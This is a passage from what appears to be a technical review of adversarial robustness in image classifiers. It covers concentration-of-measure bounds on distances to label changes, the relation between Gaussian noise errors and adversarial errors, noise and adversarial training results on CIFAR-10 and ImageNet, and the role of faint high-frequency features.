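The theorem needs a precise version of this smoothness. It requires a function ω, the modulus of continuity, such that for every pair of latent vectors

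‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖).

Two latent vectors at a distance t thus give images at most ω(t) apart. In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, where L is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which g can stretch a distance. With L = 3, a latent step of 0.5 moves the image by at most 1.5. In the general form, ω(0) can also be above zero, which allows g to jump, but the theorem then gives no information about perturbations shorter than the jump.

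### The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which Borell and, separately, Sudakov and Tsirelson proved in the 1970s. If a set A of latent vectors has Gaussian probability Φ(a), then the points within a distance t of A, including A itself, have a probability of at least Φ(a + t). When A is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a plane, the probability is exactly Φ(a + t), the smallest possible for any set as probable as A.

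For example, the half-space where the first latent number is below −2.33 has a probability of 1%. Half of all latent vectors lie within a distance of 2.33 of it, and 99% lie within 4.65. If A instead contains the vectors whose first number is below −2.58 or above 2.58, its probability is also 1%, but about 80% of latent vectors lie within 2.33 of it.

These distances don't depend on k, but a typical latent vector has a length close to √k. With k = 2, a distance of 4.65 would span most of the distribution. With k = 100, a typical vector has a length of about 10, and with k = 10,000 about 100, so 4.65 is less than a twentieth of its length. In a high-dimensional Gaussian, nearly every point is therefore close, compared with its length, to any set that has at least 1% of the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

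### The proof, step by step

Take any classifier at all, and let pᵢ be the share of generated images to which it gives label i.

1. Sort the latent vectors by label. Let Bᵢ be the set of all z whose image g(z) gets label i. These regions fill the latent space without overlapping, and Bᵢ has probability pᵢ.
2. Choose one label i and let A be all the other regions together. A has probability 1 − pᵢ, which we can write as Φ(aᵢ). By the isoperimetric inequality, the points within t of A have a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + t). Subtracting A itself leaves the part of Bᵢ that lies within t of a different label, with a probability of at least Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ).
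3. Move from latent vectors to images. If z is in that part of Bᵢ, some z′ within t of it has a different label. By the smoothness condition, g(z′) is within ω(t) of g(z), so the image g(z) has a label change within ω(t).
4. Add up the labels. Each z has only one label, so nothing counts twice.

The share of images with a label change within ω(t) is therefore at least

Σᵢ [Φ(aᵢ + t) − Φ(aᵢ)].

If no label covers more than half of the images, this is at least 1 − √(π/2) × e^(−t²/2).

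For t = 2, which corresponds to a perturbation of size 2L, the simpler formula gives 1 − 1.253 × 0.135 = 0.83, so at least 83% of images lie within 2L of a label change. The full sum raises this lower bound to 95% for two equally common labels and 99.5% for ten.

Whether 2L is small depends on the length of the images. Fawzi and colleagues scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, about √k. If L = 1, then 2L is 20% of a typical image's length for k = 100, and 2% for k = 10,000. The argument therefore works only if L is much smaller than √k, which requires a smooth generator with many latent dimensions.

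The theorem bounds worst-case distances and gives no error rate for random noise. It guarantees that, for most images, some perturbation of size 2L changes the label, but the share of random perturbations that do so could be large or practically zero. Pixel noise also isn't a step in latent space.

### Label changes, errors and people

The theorem covers any change in the classifier's label, whether or not it is a mistake. If a generator can gradually turn a 3 into an 8, the correct label has to change somewhere along the way, and a perfect classifier changes its answer there too. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) point out in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* that the same proof works for errors. Let A be the set of latent vectors whose images the classifier gets wrong. If A has probability 1%, at least half of all images lie within 2.33L of an error.

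Human vision is also a classifier, so the theorem applies to people. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with a very large k, tiny perturbations would change how people classify most images. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if tiny changes don't fool people, such a generator can't describe natural images. They suggest low-dimensional or less smooth models instead, such as those with a separate generator for each class.

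*Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of the result in which each class has its own generator. Cats and dogs come from different Gaussians, so no latent path has to lead from one to the other, and the proof no longer implies that a perfect classifier must have label changes near its images. It only shows how much, at least, perturbations add to the errors a classifier already makes. If a classifier gets 5% of each class wrong, perturbations of size L reduce its worst-case accuracy to 74% or less.

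### Which classifiers reach the limit

Suppose a classifier has two labels and the plane z₁ = 0 separates them in latent space. Suppose also that the smoothness condition holds with equality, so that g never shrinks a distance. A latent vector then lies within t of the other label exactly when its first coordinate is between −t and t. This has probability 2Φ(t) − 1, the same value the theorem gives for two equally common labels, so this classifier keeps its images as far from a label change as the theorem allows.

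A curved latent boundary does worse because more points lie near it, as with the split set in the earlier example. With three or more labels, no classifier reaches the limit exactly, because each region would have to be a half-space and only two half-spaces fit together without overlapping. "Flat" here describes the boundary in latent space, whereas the flat-boundary theorems use it for the boundary in pixel space. Since g is not linear, a flat boundary in latent space can correspond to a strongly curved one in pixel space.

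To show how vulnerable a classifier can be to small changes, Fawzi and colleagues divide the latent space into a checkerboard of cubes with sides of length 1, giving neighbouring cubes opposite labels. For t up to ½, the share of latent vectors within t of a label change is then at least 1 − (1 − t)^k. For k = 100 dimensions and t = 0.05, that is at least 99.4%, compared with 4% if the boundary were a single flat plane.

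The guaranteed distance also shrinks as the number of labels grows. With two equally common labels, at least half of the latent vectors lie within 0.67 of a label change. This distance is 0.36 with ten labels and 0.20 with 1,000. It shrinks because each label has a smaller region, and most of a small region's Gaussian probability lies close to its edge. The decline is slow, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of labels. Adding labels therefore strengthens this guarantee, whereas it weakened the guarantee in the 2016 flat-boundary theorem.

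### Leaving the generated images, and imperfect generators

The proof gives an upper limit on the distance from a generated image to another generated image with a different label. A real attacker can also change the pixels to make images that the generator can't produce. These extra options can only shorten the distance to a label change, so the upper limit still holds.

Fawzi and colleagues show that no theorem covering all classifiers could lower the limit for an unrestricted attacker by more than a factor of 2. They modify a classifier so that it gives each input the label of the nearest generated image. Suppose an input x′ gets a different label from the generated image x, and let x* be the generated image nearest to x′. Then x* has the same label as x′ and is at least as close to x′ as x is, so x and x* are at most twice as far apart as x and x′. An unrestricted attack on the modified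 classifier therefore needs at least half the distance that an attack within the generated images needs.

The generator doesn't have to match real images perfectly either. If moving the generated images by an average distance of δ would turn them into the real ones, the average distance from a real image to a label change is at most 0.47L + δ, for ten equally common labels and a generator with Lipschitz constant L.

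A related theorem covers perturbations that fool two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on 2% of generated images, and no label is too common, at least 79% of images have a perturbation of size 2L that changes both classifiers' labels. Attackers had already found such perturbations in practice.

### How close real networks come to the limit

Fawzi and colleagues compared their limits with trained networks on the datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains colour photographs of house numbers. Their generator, with k = 100, was a DCGAN, a convolutional network that learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

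They measured the distance from each image to a label change in latent space, in pixels while staying among generated images, and in pixels with no restriction. They divided latent distances by the average length of the latent vectors and pixel distances by the average length of the images, then reported the 25th percentile. A pixel distance of 0.03 means that for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 3% of the average image length is enough to change the label.

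| Images and classifier | Test error | Latent space | Pixels, generated images only | Pixels, any change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SVHN: upper limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| LeNet, 2 layers | 11% | 0.0061 | 0.033 | 0.0039 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.8% | 0.0061 | 0.031 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-101 | 4.2% | 0.0066 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| **CIFAR-10: upper limit** | – | 0.016 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| VGG | 5.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0048 | 0.00023 |
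| Wide ResNet | 3.9% | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.00020 |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 16.0% | 0.0036 | 0.0083 | 0.0020 |

The latent limit of 0.016 follows from the theorem. With ten equally common labels, a quarter of latent vectors must lie within 0.158 of a label change, and dividing this distance by the vectors' average length of about 10 gives the limit. The limit does not depend on smoothness, so the latent column is the cleanest test of the isoperimetric argument. The networks come fairly close to the limit. The SVHN networks fall short by a factor of about 2.5, and the CIFAR-10 networks by a factor of 4 to 6. By comparison, the value for a checkerboard classifier would be at most 0.0003.

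The gap is larger in pixels. Even among generated images, the SVHN networks are 11 to 12 times below the limit and the CIFAR-10 networks 12 to 21 times. Part of the gap comes from the proof, which allows g to stretch every latent step as much as it stretches the worst one. It stretches most steps less, so the true limit is probably lower than 0.36 or 0.10. The published limits are also estimates. Fawzi and colleagues took 100 latent vectors and used gradient ascent to search for the nearby step that changed each image most. This search can miss the largest change, which would make the computed limit too low.

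When an attacker may change the pixels freely, the CIFAR-10 networks' margins are 50 to 500 times smaller than the theorem's upper limit. The theorem would still hold if the margins were 50 times larger, so it can't explain most of why they are so small, at least with this generator. The last two rows of the table also show that ordinary training leaves room for improvement. Adversarial training increased the unrestricted distance tenfold, though the test error rose from 3.9% to 16.0%. Fawzi and colleagues expected that better classifiers and tighter estimates would eventually close the gap between the measured margins and the limit.

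Zhang and colleagues also found a large gap. They trained an ordinary generator on MNIST digits and estimated its Lipschitz constant at 27. With that value, the 2018 theorem gives no useful limit for perturbations shorter than 3.0. Their generators for single digits were smoother, with constants between about 8 and 10 for the digits 0 to 4. They then generated images from ten ImageNet classes and trained classifiers on them to resist attack. For perturbations of size 2.0, their theory allows an accuracy of up to 81.8%, but the best classifier reached 49.1%. The true limit is probably higher, because they estimated the constants by trying random latent steps, which rarely find the steepest direction. When they restricted the attack to generated images, the classifiers came much closer to the limit, which implies that much of the remaining vulnerability is to perturbed images that the generator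 doesn't produce.

### Related concentration arguments

Several other groups used the same geometry at about the same time. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced a task in which networks do come close to the limit. The classifier has to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. The spheres don't touch, so a perfect classifier exists. If a classifier misclassifies a small share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√500, which is 0.10 for an error rate of 1%.

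Three very different networks stayed close to this limit throughout training. One made no errors on 20 million random test points, yet a search found errors at an average distance of 0.18. On this task, the only way to push errors further away is to make fewer of them. For MNIST, by contrast, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contained 1% of the digits and was an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. A real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, about a fifth as far.

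Mahloujifar and colleagues proved a theorem that does not require a Gaussian. It covers any space in which most points lie close to every set with at least half of the probability. Suppose that less than 1% of points lie further than a distance b from any such set. If a classifier has a 1% error rate, then more than half of all points lie within b of an error. Otherwise, the points further than b from every error would make up at least half of the space, so some errors would have to lie within b of them, which is a contradiction. It follows that more than 99% of points lie within 2b of an error. Spheres, cubes and many other standard spaces meet the theorem's condition, but it is unclear whether images do. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports that real image classes occupy far smaller volumes than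 such theories usually assume.

Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, proved a similar result for distributions that satisfy a "transport-cost inequality", a bound on how far one must move probability to turn the distribution into a different one. Gaussians satisfy it, and so does any distribution a Lipschitz generator produces from them, so the latent space model is a special case. The guarantee is weaker because it is more general. For a class with 1% errors, it places half of the images within 4.2L of an error, while the isoperimetric inequality places them within 2.33L. Dohmatob also attacked a network trained on MNIST and found that accuracy fell slowly at first and then rapidly, as the theorem predicts. This is weak support, because networks that don't meet the theorem's assumptions could easily show the same pattern.

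*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) derives a lower bound on error under attack that, unlike most of these results, doesn't assume the classifier already makes errors. For a problem with two classes, the method pairs images of one class with images of the other. If an attacker can move both images in a pair to the same point, every classifier must get at least one of them wrong there, even if it makes no mistakes on clean images. The more of these pairs there are, the higher the minimum error rate under attack. The bound therefore depends on how close the two classes are to each other, and it falls to zero if they are far apart compared with the size of the attack.

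## Noise errors as ordinary test errors

Ford and colleagues start from the noise errors themselves, rather than from the margin or the distribution of images as the theories so far do. Every classifier gets some new photographs wrong, and they see no reason to expect fewer mistakes on noisy ones, which differ more from the training images. On this view, noise errors are ordinary failures to generalize. Adversarial perturbations then need no separate explanation, because if a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph and its decision boundary is roughly flat, some misclassified image must lie very close to the photograph.

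### Predicting the nearest error

For a flat boundary, the formula μ = Φ(−r/σ) can be solved for the distance to the nearest error, r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). At an error rate of 1%, this gives r = 2.33σ. One can therefore predict this distance from the noise level at which a network fails 1% of the time, without running an attack.

Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, an attack that changes the image in many small steps to make the network's answer worse, while staying within a fixed distance of the original. They searched up to a distance of 1. They tested networks with ordinary training, networks trained on noise of up to σ = 0.4, and one CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training.

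Most images lay close to the line r = 2.33σ. Noise training and adversarial training both increased the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error together, as the formula implies. Noise training increased the tolerated noise more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network was furthest from the line, because its nearest errors were further away than its noise error rate implied. Unlike the subspace tests of Fawzi and colleagues, these measurements used plain random noise.

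The predicted and measured distances agree less closely for single pictures. In the CIFAR-10 picture that the network sometimes labelled "frog" under noise, the attack found a frog error at 0.159, about twice the predicted distance of 0.081. The published figures for this picture aren't quite consistent, because at σ = 0.04 the formula gives 0.081 for an error rate of 2.1%, but the reported rate for "frog" is 0.21%, which gives 0.115. In an ImageNet picture of a panda, noise of σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of copies. The predicted distance was 0.246, and the attack found a poodle error at 0.189.

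A second attack on the panda, which allowed any wrong label, reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, the network would label 38% of the noisy copies "indri". Unless it does, the indri region must be much narrower than a half-space.

Ford and colleagues also added noise at σ = 0.05 to many copies of one picture, and a CIFAR-10 network misclassified about 1.7% of them. These errors were each about 2.8 from the clean picture, but the average of many of them was also misclassified and was only 0.33 away. Averaging cancels the parts of the noise that point in unrelated directions, so the errors must share a direction, as they would if they all lay beyond one flat boundary. The attack found an error 0.12 from the clean picture, close to the 0.11 that the formula gives.

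Other measurements fit the formula less well. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart, and an adversarial attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of those images, up to ten times as long as the adversarial one. For about 41% of the images, at least one random perturbation changed the predicted label. With a flat boundary at the measured distance, this would happen for about one image in 30,000. Either the boundary bends towards the image, or the attack often overestimated the margin. The overestimate would have to be by a factor of about 1.6 to explain the result.

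One network for MNIST digits is an exception to this pattern. Adversarial training made it resistant to small changes in every pixel but worse at handling noise. Under noise with σ = 0.3, it got 78.2% of digits right, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which turns a random fifth of the pixels black, it got 27.5% right, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network.

The likely reason is that a network can learn to apply a threshold that turns every pixel fully black or fully white, as Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already noticed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. With a threshold of 0.5, an attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.3 can't affect a black pixel. But Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 pushes about 5% of black pixels over the threshold, turning them white. Such a network is nothing like a linear classifier, so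 its noise errors are a poor guide to how close its nearest adversarial error is.

### Errors near noisy pictures

Ford and colleagues' second argument holds for a boundary of any shape. The noisy copies of a photograph form a Gaussian cloud around it, so the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to them. If the network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This distance equals the margin of a flat boundary with the same error rate.

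This argument requires no theory of where images come from, because the experimenter generates the noise and knows its distribution exactly. It still holds when the noisy images are clipped, because clipping never moves two images further apart. Even with noise as strong as σ = 0.6, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ to keep errors at least 5.0 away from a typical noisy image.

Real networks come close to this limit. Ford and colleagues took five networks, made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy and recorded the median distance to an error. The distances were nearly as large as the inequality allows for networks with those error rates. The limit from the Gaussian latent space was far looser. When a network is this close to the limit, the distance from noisy images to errors can increase substantially only if the noise error rate falls. Adversarial training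 on CIFAR-10 increased this distance, and most of the increase came with a lower noise error rate.

The inequality covers noisy pictures, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. The inequality allows, for example, a classifier that gets a CIFAR-10 picture wrong at every point more than 5.71 from the clean original and at no point closer. Noise of σ = 0.1 typically has a length of about 5.54, and about 1% of draws are longer than 5.71, so the noise error rate is about 1%. A typical noisy copy is then about 0.17 from an error, but the clean picture has none within 5.71. For clean pictures, the claim that noise errors imply nearby errors therefore rests on the measurements of flatness.

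### Training on noisy pictures

If networks misclassify noisy images because they weren't trained on any, training on noise should help. Ford and colleagues trained networks with fresh Gaussian noise added to every image and tested them at the same noise level σ.

| Network and images | σ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.025 | 100% | 94.8% | 5.2 |
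| | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% | 9.6 |
| | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% | 22.4 |
| | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% | 37.2 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 0 | 91.5% | 75.9% | 15.6 |
| | 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% | 15.1 |
| | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% | 13.1 |
| | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% | 11.2 |

The CIFAR-10 results closely fit the idea that noise errors are ordinary test errors. Under noise at σ = 0.15, the network recognized almost every training photograph but misclassified more than a fifth of new ones. It had enough capacity to handle noisy pictures, but what it learned from the training photographs didn't fully carry over to new ones. The errors were also spread across many images. In a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had a noise error rate of at least one in a thousand.

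On ImageNet, by contrast, noise narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Between clean pictures and σ = 0.4, test accuracy fell by 10.7 points and training accuracy by 13.2. The network couldn't fit the noisy training pictures as well as the clean ones, so a failure to generalize can't account for the whole loss in test accuracy. The poorer fit may be because ImageNet has more than a million training photographs, which are harder to memorize than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, or because strong noise removes details that a network needs to tell 1,000 classes apart.

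Noise training still raised the accuracy of Inception v3 on the Gaussian noise of ImageNet-C from 40.3% to 67.5%, averaged over the five severities. It helped about as much with shot noise (38.7% to 67.5%) and impulse noise (38.0% to 66.4%), neither of which the network had trained on. Geirhos and colleagues had found in 2018 that the benefit doesn't always carry over this easily.

The same training reduced accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0% and on low contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%, probably because it makes networks depend on coarse patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. The drop was larger on CIFAR-10, where training with noise of up to σ = 0.1 reduced accuracy at the most severe contrast setting from 85.7% to 19.4%.

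These ImageNet figures come from tests in which the noise was added in the computer's memory. The public version of ImageNet-C instead stores the noisy images as JPEG files, which discard some detail to save space. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained Inception v3 classified 57% of the images correctly in memory but only 10% from the JPEG files. It labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards, though a person can hardly see the difference. Over all five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training improved accuracy by 27 percentage points in memory but by less than 4 on the JPEG files. Compression makes the noise in neighbouring pixels no longer independent, and the network had apparently learned to handle only independent noise.

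Ford and colleagues also tested several published defences against adversarial attacks, including JPEG compression, random resizing and a method that removes noise. Other researchers had shown that these defences only made errors harder for an attack to find and did not move them further from the original image. None of the defences improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, as we would expect if noise errors and adversarial errors lie beyond the same boundary.

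Later results give stronger evidence that adversarial training helps against random noise than that training on noise helps against attacks. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods across 229 networks and seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random perturbations too, often by more than training on random perturbations did. Training on random perturbations preserved more accuracy on clean pictures and had a smaller generalization gap, but it gave less protection against attacks. The benchmark draws its perturbations from a small region around each picture, so the ranking may not hold for strong noise. Ford and colleagues measured 91.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C shot noise for a noise-trained network and 82.8% for an adversarially trained one.

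Sutton and colleagues found less benefit against attacks than the moderate improvement Ford and colleagues had reported. On CIFAR-10, training with large random perturbations hardly reduced the share of images on which an attack could succeed, and it lowered accuracy a lot. The results may differ partly because the two groups used different measures. A larger margin means that an attacker needs a longer perturbation, but the attack may still succeed.

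### The source of the noise errors

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, accept that noise errors would naturally account for adversarial ones, but object that neither Fawzi and colleagues nor Ford and colleagues try to explain where the noise errors come from. The objection is logically right. Both the half-space formula and the isoperimetric inequality start from the noise error rate μ and produce a distance, so neither can show why μ is 1% and not one in a billion.

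Ilyas and colleagues argue that networks learn "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. To show that such patterns exist, they gave each CIFAR-10 training picture a random new label and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it under that label. To a person, almost all the resulting pictures look mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures, and it correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures. The tiny perturbations must therefore have contained information about the classes. Ilyas and colleagues expect added noise to damage these features more than others.

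Non-robust features complicate the idea that noise errors are failures to generalize, because these features do carry over to new clean photographs. If noise causes errors by wiping them out, the network has learned something true about photographs that stops being useful once noise is present.

The best defense of Ford and colleagues' view is that noise errors don't need a special cause. A good CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 5% of clean test images, and few people attribute those errors to the geometry of high-dimensional space. Noisy images are harder to classify, so more errors are unsurprising. The gap between 99.9% and 77.5% supports this, because it appears even when the network has trained on the same kind of noise it is tested on. This view also replaces a hard problem with an easier one, since researchers can measure noise errors by counting them, whereas finding the nearest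 adversarial error requires a difficult search.

I find this reply convincing for CIFAR-10 networks trained on noise.

The explanation that noise errors are ordinary test errors is weaker for networks trained only on clean images, which produced most of the noise errors in the literature. Calling their errors ordinary doesn't explain why mild noise lowers accuracy by a few points in one network and by dozens of points in another.

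The two camps agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that sensitivity to noise can be a sign of non-robust features, and that learning from too few examples can also produce adversarial errors. They contrast two possibilities. Networks may react to meaningless patterns, which better training would prevent, or they may react to useful ones. Their experiment with mislabelled pictures shows that the useful patterns matter, but it doesn't rule out that networks also react to meaningless ones.

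### How much data noise robustness needs

If noise errors are failures to generalize, more training data should reduce them. The extra data could be new photographs or more noisy copies of the existing ones.

Making only 5% to 10% of the training pictures noisy can produce most of the improvement on noisy test pictures. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, where they trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and varied the noisy share from none to all. On test pictures with a fifth of their pixels replaced by salt-and-pepper noise, accuracy rose from about 25% with no noisy training pictures to about 91% when 10% to 20% of them were noisy, almost as high as on clean pictures. Accuracy also improved under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, but it stayed clearly lower than at σ = 0.1. Salt-and-pepper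 noise leaves most pixels intact, so a network can learn to ignore the specks, whereas Gaussian noise changes every pixel.

Ford and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on 50,000 photographs 200 times, with fresh noise each time. The network still reached only 77.5% accuracy after training on about 10 million noisy pictures, so too few noisy copies can't be what held it back. The remaining possible explanations are that there were too few different photographs or that the noisy ones contained too little information.

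Training on clean images as well as noisy ones can help a network classify noisy images. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026, *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*) trained networks on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR, using impulse noise that replaced 65% of the values. A network that alternated between ten passes through clean images and five through noisy ones did better on noisy test images than a network trained only on noisy images.

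A lighter schedule, with one pass of Gaussian noise after every five clean passes, reduced the error on clean CIFAR-100 images from 25.7% to 24.9% and the average error on corruptions other than noise from 47.1% to 43.2%. That average could still include higher errors on fog or contrast, but occasional noise seems to avoid much of the harm that constant noise did to the networks of Ford and colleagues.

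Wiemann and colleagues also work out what Gaussian noise does to training. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. For small noise ε, the loss at x + ε is roughly the loss at x, plus a term proportional to ε, plus a term that depends on the curvature of the loss. Positive and negative noise cancel in the middle term. On average, the network therefore minimizes

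clean loss + (σ²/2) × (sum of the second derivatives of the loss over all pixel values).

Noise training thus penalizes a loss that curves sharply upwards around the training photographs. The formula doesn't guarantee that the loss will curve less around new photographs, so a gap like the one seen on CIFAR-10 is possible.

Theoretical results are mixed on whether robustness takes more training data than ordinary accuracy. For worst-case perturbations, Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning can require far more data than ordinary learning, whatever the training method. In their simple model, as Ilyas and colleagues summarize it, one example is enough for an accurate classifier, but a robust one needs a number that grows like √d, where d is the input dimension. Ford and colleagues see their own gap as a parallel, but *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves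 that the parallel can fail. It constructs a learning problem in which resisting all but a small share of perturbations takes no more data than ordinary learning, while resisting every perturbation takes more. Resisting random noise is closer to the first goal, so it needn't take as much data as resisting an attacker.

The second goal is hard to meet in practice. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks with provable robustness, cites measurements on CIFAR-10 in which doubling the training set added about 5% to the accuracy that a proof could guarantee. The best network without such a proof used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. Comparable measurements for random noise would show whether the gap at σ = 0.15 closes faster.

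Some of that gap may be impossible to close. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that even the best possible classifier has limited accuracy under random perturbations, and that this limit falls between those for clean images and for adversarial attacks. Where noise makes a cat and a dog produce the same image, no classifier can get both right. These errors aren't failures to generalize, and testing people on the same small, noisy CIFAR-10 images would roughly indicate how common they are.

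## Reliance on fine detail that noise destroys

A network trained on clean photographs may learn to recognize a cat partly by the texture of its fur, or by patterns too faint for a person to notice. Both can predict the label well on clean photographs, but noise hides them at levels that leave the cat's outline visible. If networks depend on these details, that would explain why they misclassify images at noise levels that hardly affect people. It might also explain why the decision boundary lies so close to most images.

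### Coarse and fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced light and dark stripes. The spatial frequency of a wave is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. A bright sky over a dark field is mostly a wave of about 1 cycle per image, while fur and grass consist largely of waves with many cycles. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave an image contains, and the square of that amount is the wave's power.

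White noise has the same average power at every frequency, but in natural images power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency. A wave at 100 cycles therefore has about 1/10,000 of the power of a wave at 1 cycle, and its signal-to-noise ratio is lower by the same factor. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) measured a steeper fall for ImageNet, with an exponent of 2.46, which raises the factor to about 83,000.

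If a 224 by 224 image follows the 1/f² rule and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, noise of σ = 0.1 becomes stronger than the image only at about 100 cycles per image, close to the finest detail that this resolution can show. At σ = 0.4, this happens at about 25 cycles per image, and the noise hides most of the finer detail.

The factor of 10,000 compares one coarse wave with one fine wave, but an image has far more fine waves than coarse ones. A network could make up much of the difference by combining thousands of fine waves, but only if they always lined up in the same way. This is hard because fur and grass look different in every photograph.

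### Why training favours faint patterns

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, however faint. Ilyas and colleagues define the resulting non-robust features precisely. A feature is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y times the feature is above zero. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can push that average below zero by making the most damaging small change to each image. The definition doesn't involve frequency, so a non-robust feature can be coarse as well as fine.

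They also analyse a simple case in which each class is a Gaussian cloud of images. If the patterns in the images vary independently, the best classifier for clean images weights each pattern by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance. Faint patterns vary little, so they get large weights.

Suppose images of cats and dogs differ in one coarse wave and one fine wave. The coarse wave averages +1 in cats and −1 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The fine wave is a hundred times fainter. It averages +0.01 in cats and −0.01 in dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. On clean images the two waves are equally informative, and the best classifier gives the fine wave 100 times the weight of the coarse one.

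| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error at σ = 0.1 | Typical margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse wave only | 2.3% | 2.5% | 1.0 |
| Best for clean images | 0.2% | 42% | 0.02 |
| Best for noise of σ = 0.1 | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0.97 |

Using the fine wave removes nine tenths of the errors on clean images, but it makes the classifier almost useless under mild noise. Noise training solves this problem by adding σ² to the variance of each wave, which cuts the weight of the fine wave from 800 to about 2. This also removes nearly all of the fine wave's benefit on clean images.

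Adversarial training has a similar effect in this model. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for small enough perturbations, it makes the classifier treat a wave of variance v as if its variance were

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4),

where λ is a positive number that tends to fall as the attacker's limit rises. For a very faint wave this is about 1/λ, however small v is, so the wave can no longer get an enormous weight. The model therefore predicts that both kinds of training make a network rely less on faint patterns. It also fits the expectation of Ilyas and colleagues that noise damages non-robust features most.

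### Adding one frequency at a time

Fine detail alone is enough to classify many photographs. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images. When they kept only high frequencies, the fine detail, a network classified more than 50% of the images correctly, although a person could see almost nothing in them. Accuracy was still above 30% with only the lowest frequencies, which left blobs of colour.

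They tested which frequencies a network is sensitive to by adding a single wave to each test image and measuring the error rate. The altered image is x + rvU, where x is the original image, U is a wave scaled to length 1, v is the length of the perturbation and r is +1 or −1 at random. Repeating this for every wave produces a map of the error rate by frequency. On CIFAR-10, they set v to 4 and mapped three networks: one trained normally, one trained with noise up to σ = 0.1 and one trained adversarially.

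The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest ones. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy ImageNet images showed the same pattern.

These perturbations are quite unlike white noise, which at σ = 0.1 typically moves an image by only 0.1 along any one wave, a fortieth of the distance in the CIFAR-10 maps. In a second test, closer to ordinary noise, Yin and colleagues filtered Gaussian noise to keep only one band of frequencies, then rescaled it to the same length for every band. The ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two when the noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, but the other two did far better on high-frequency noise.

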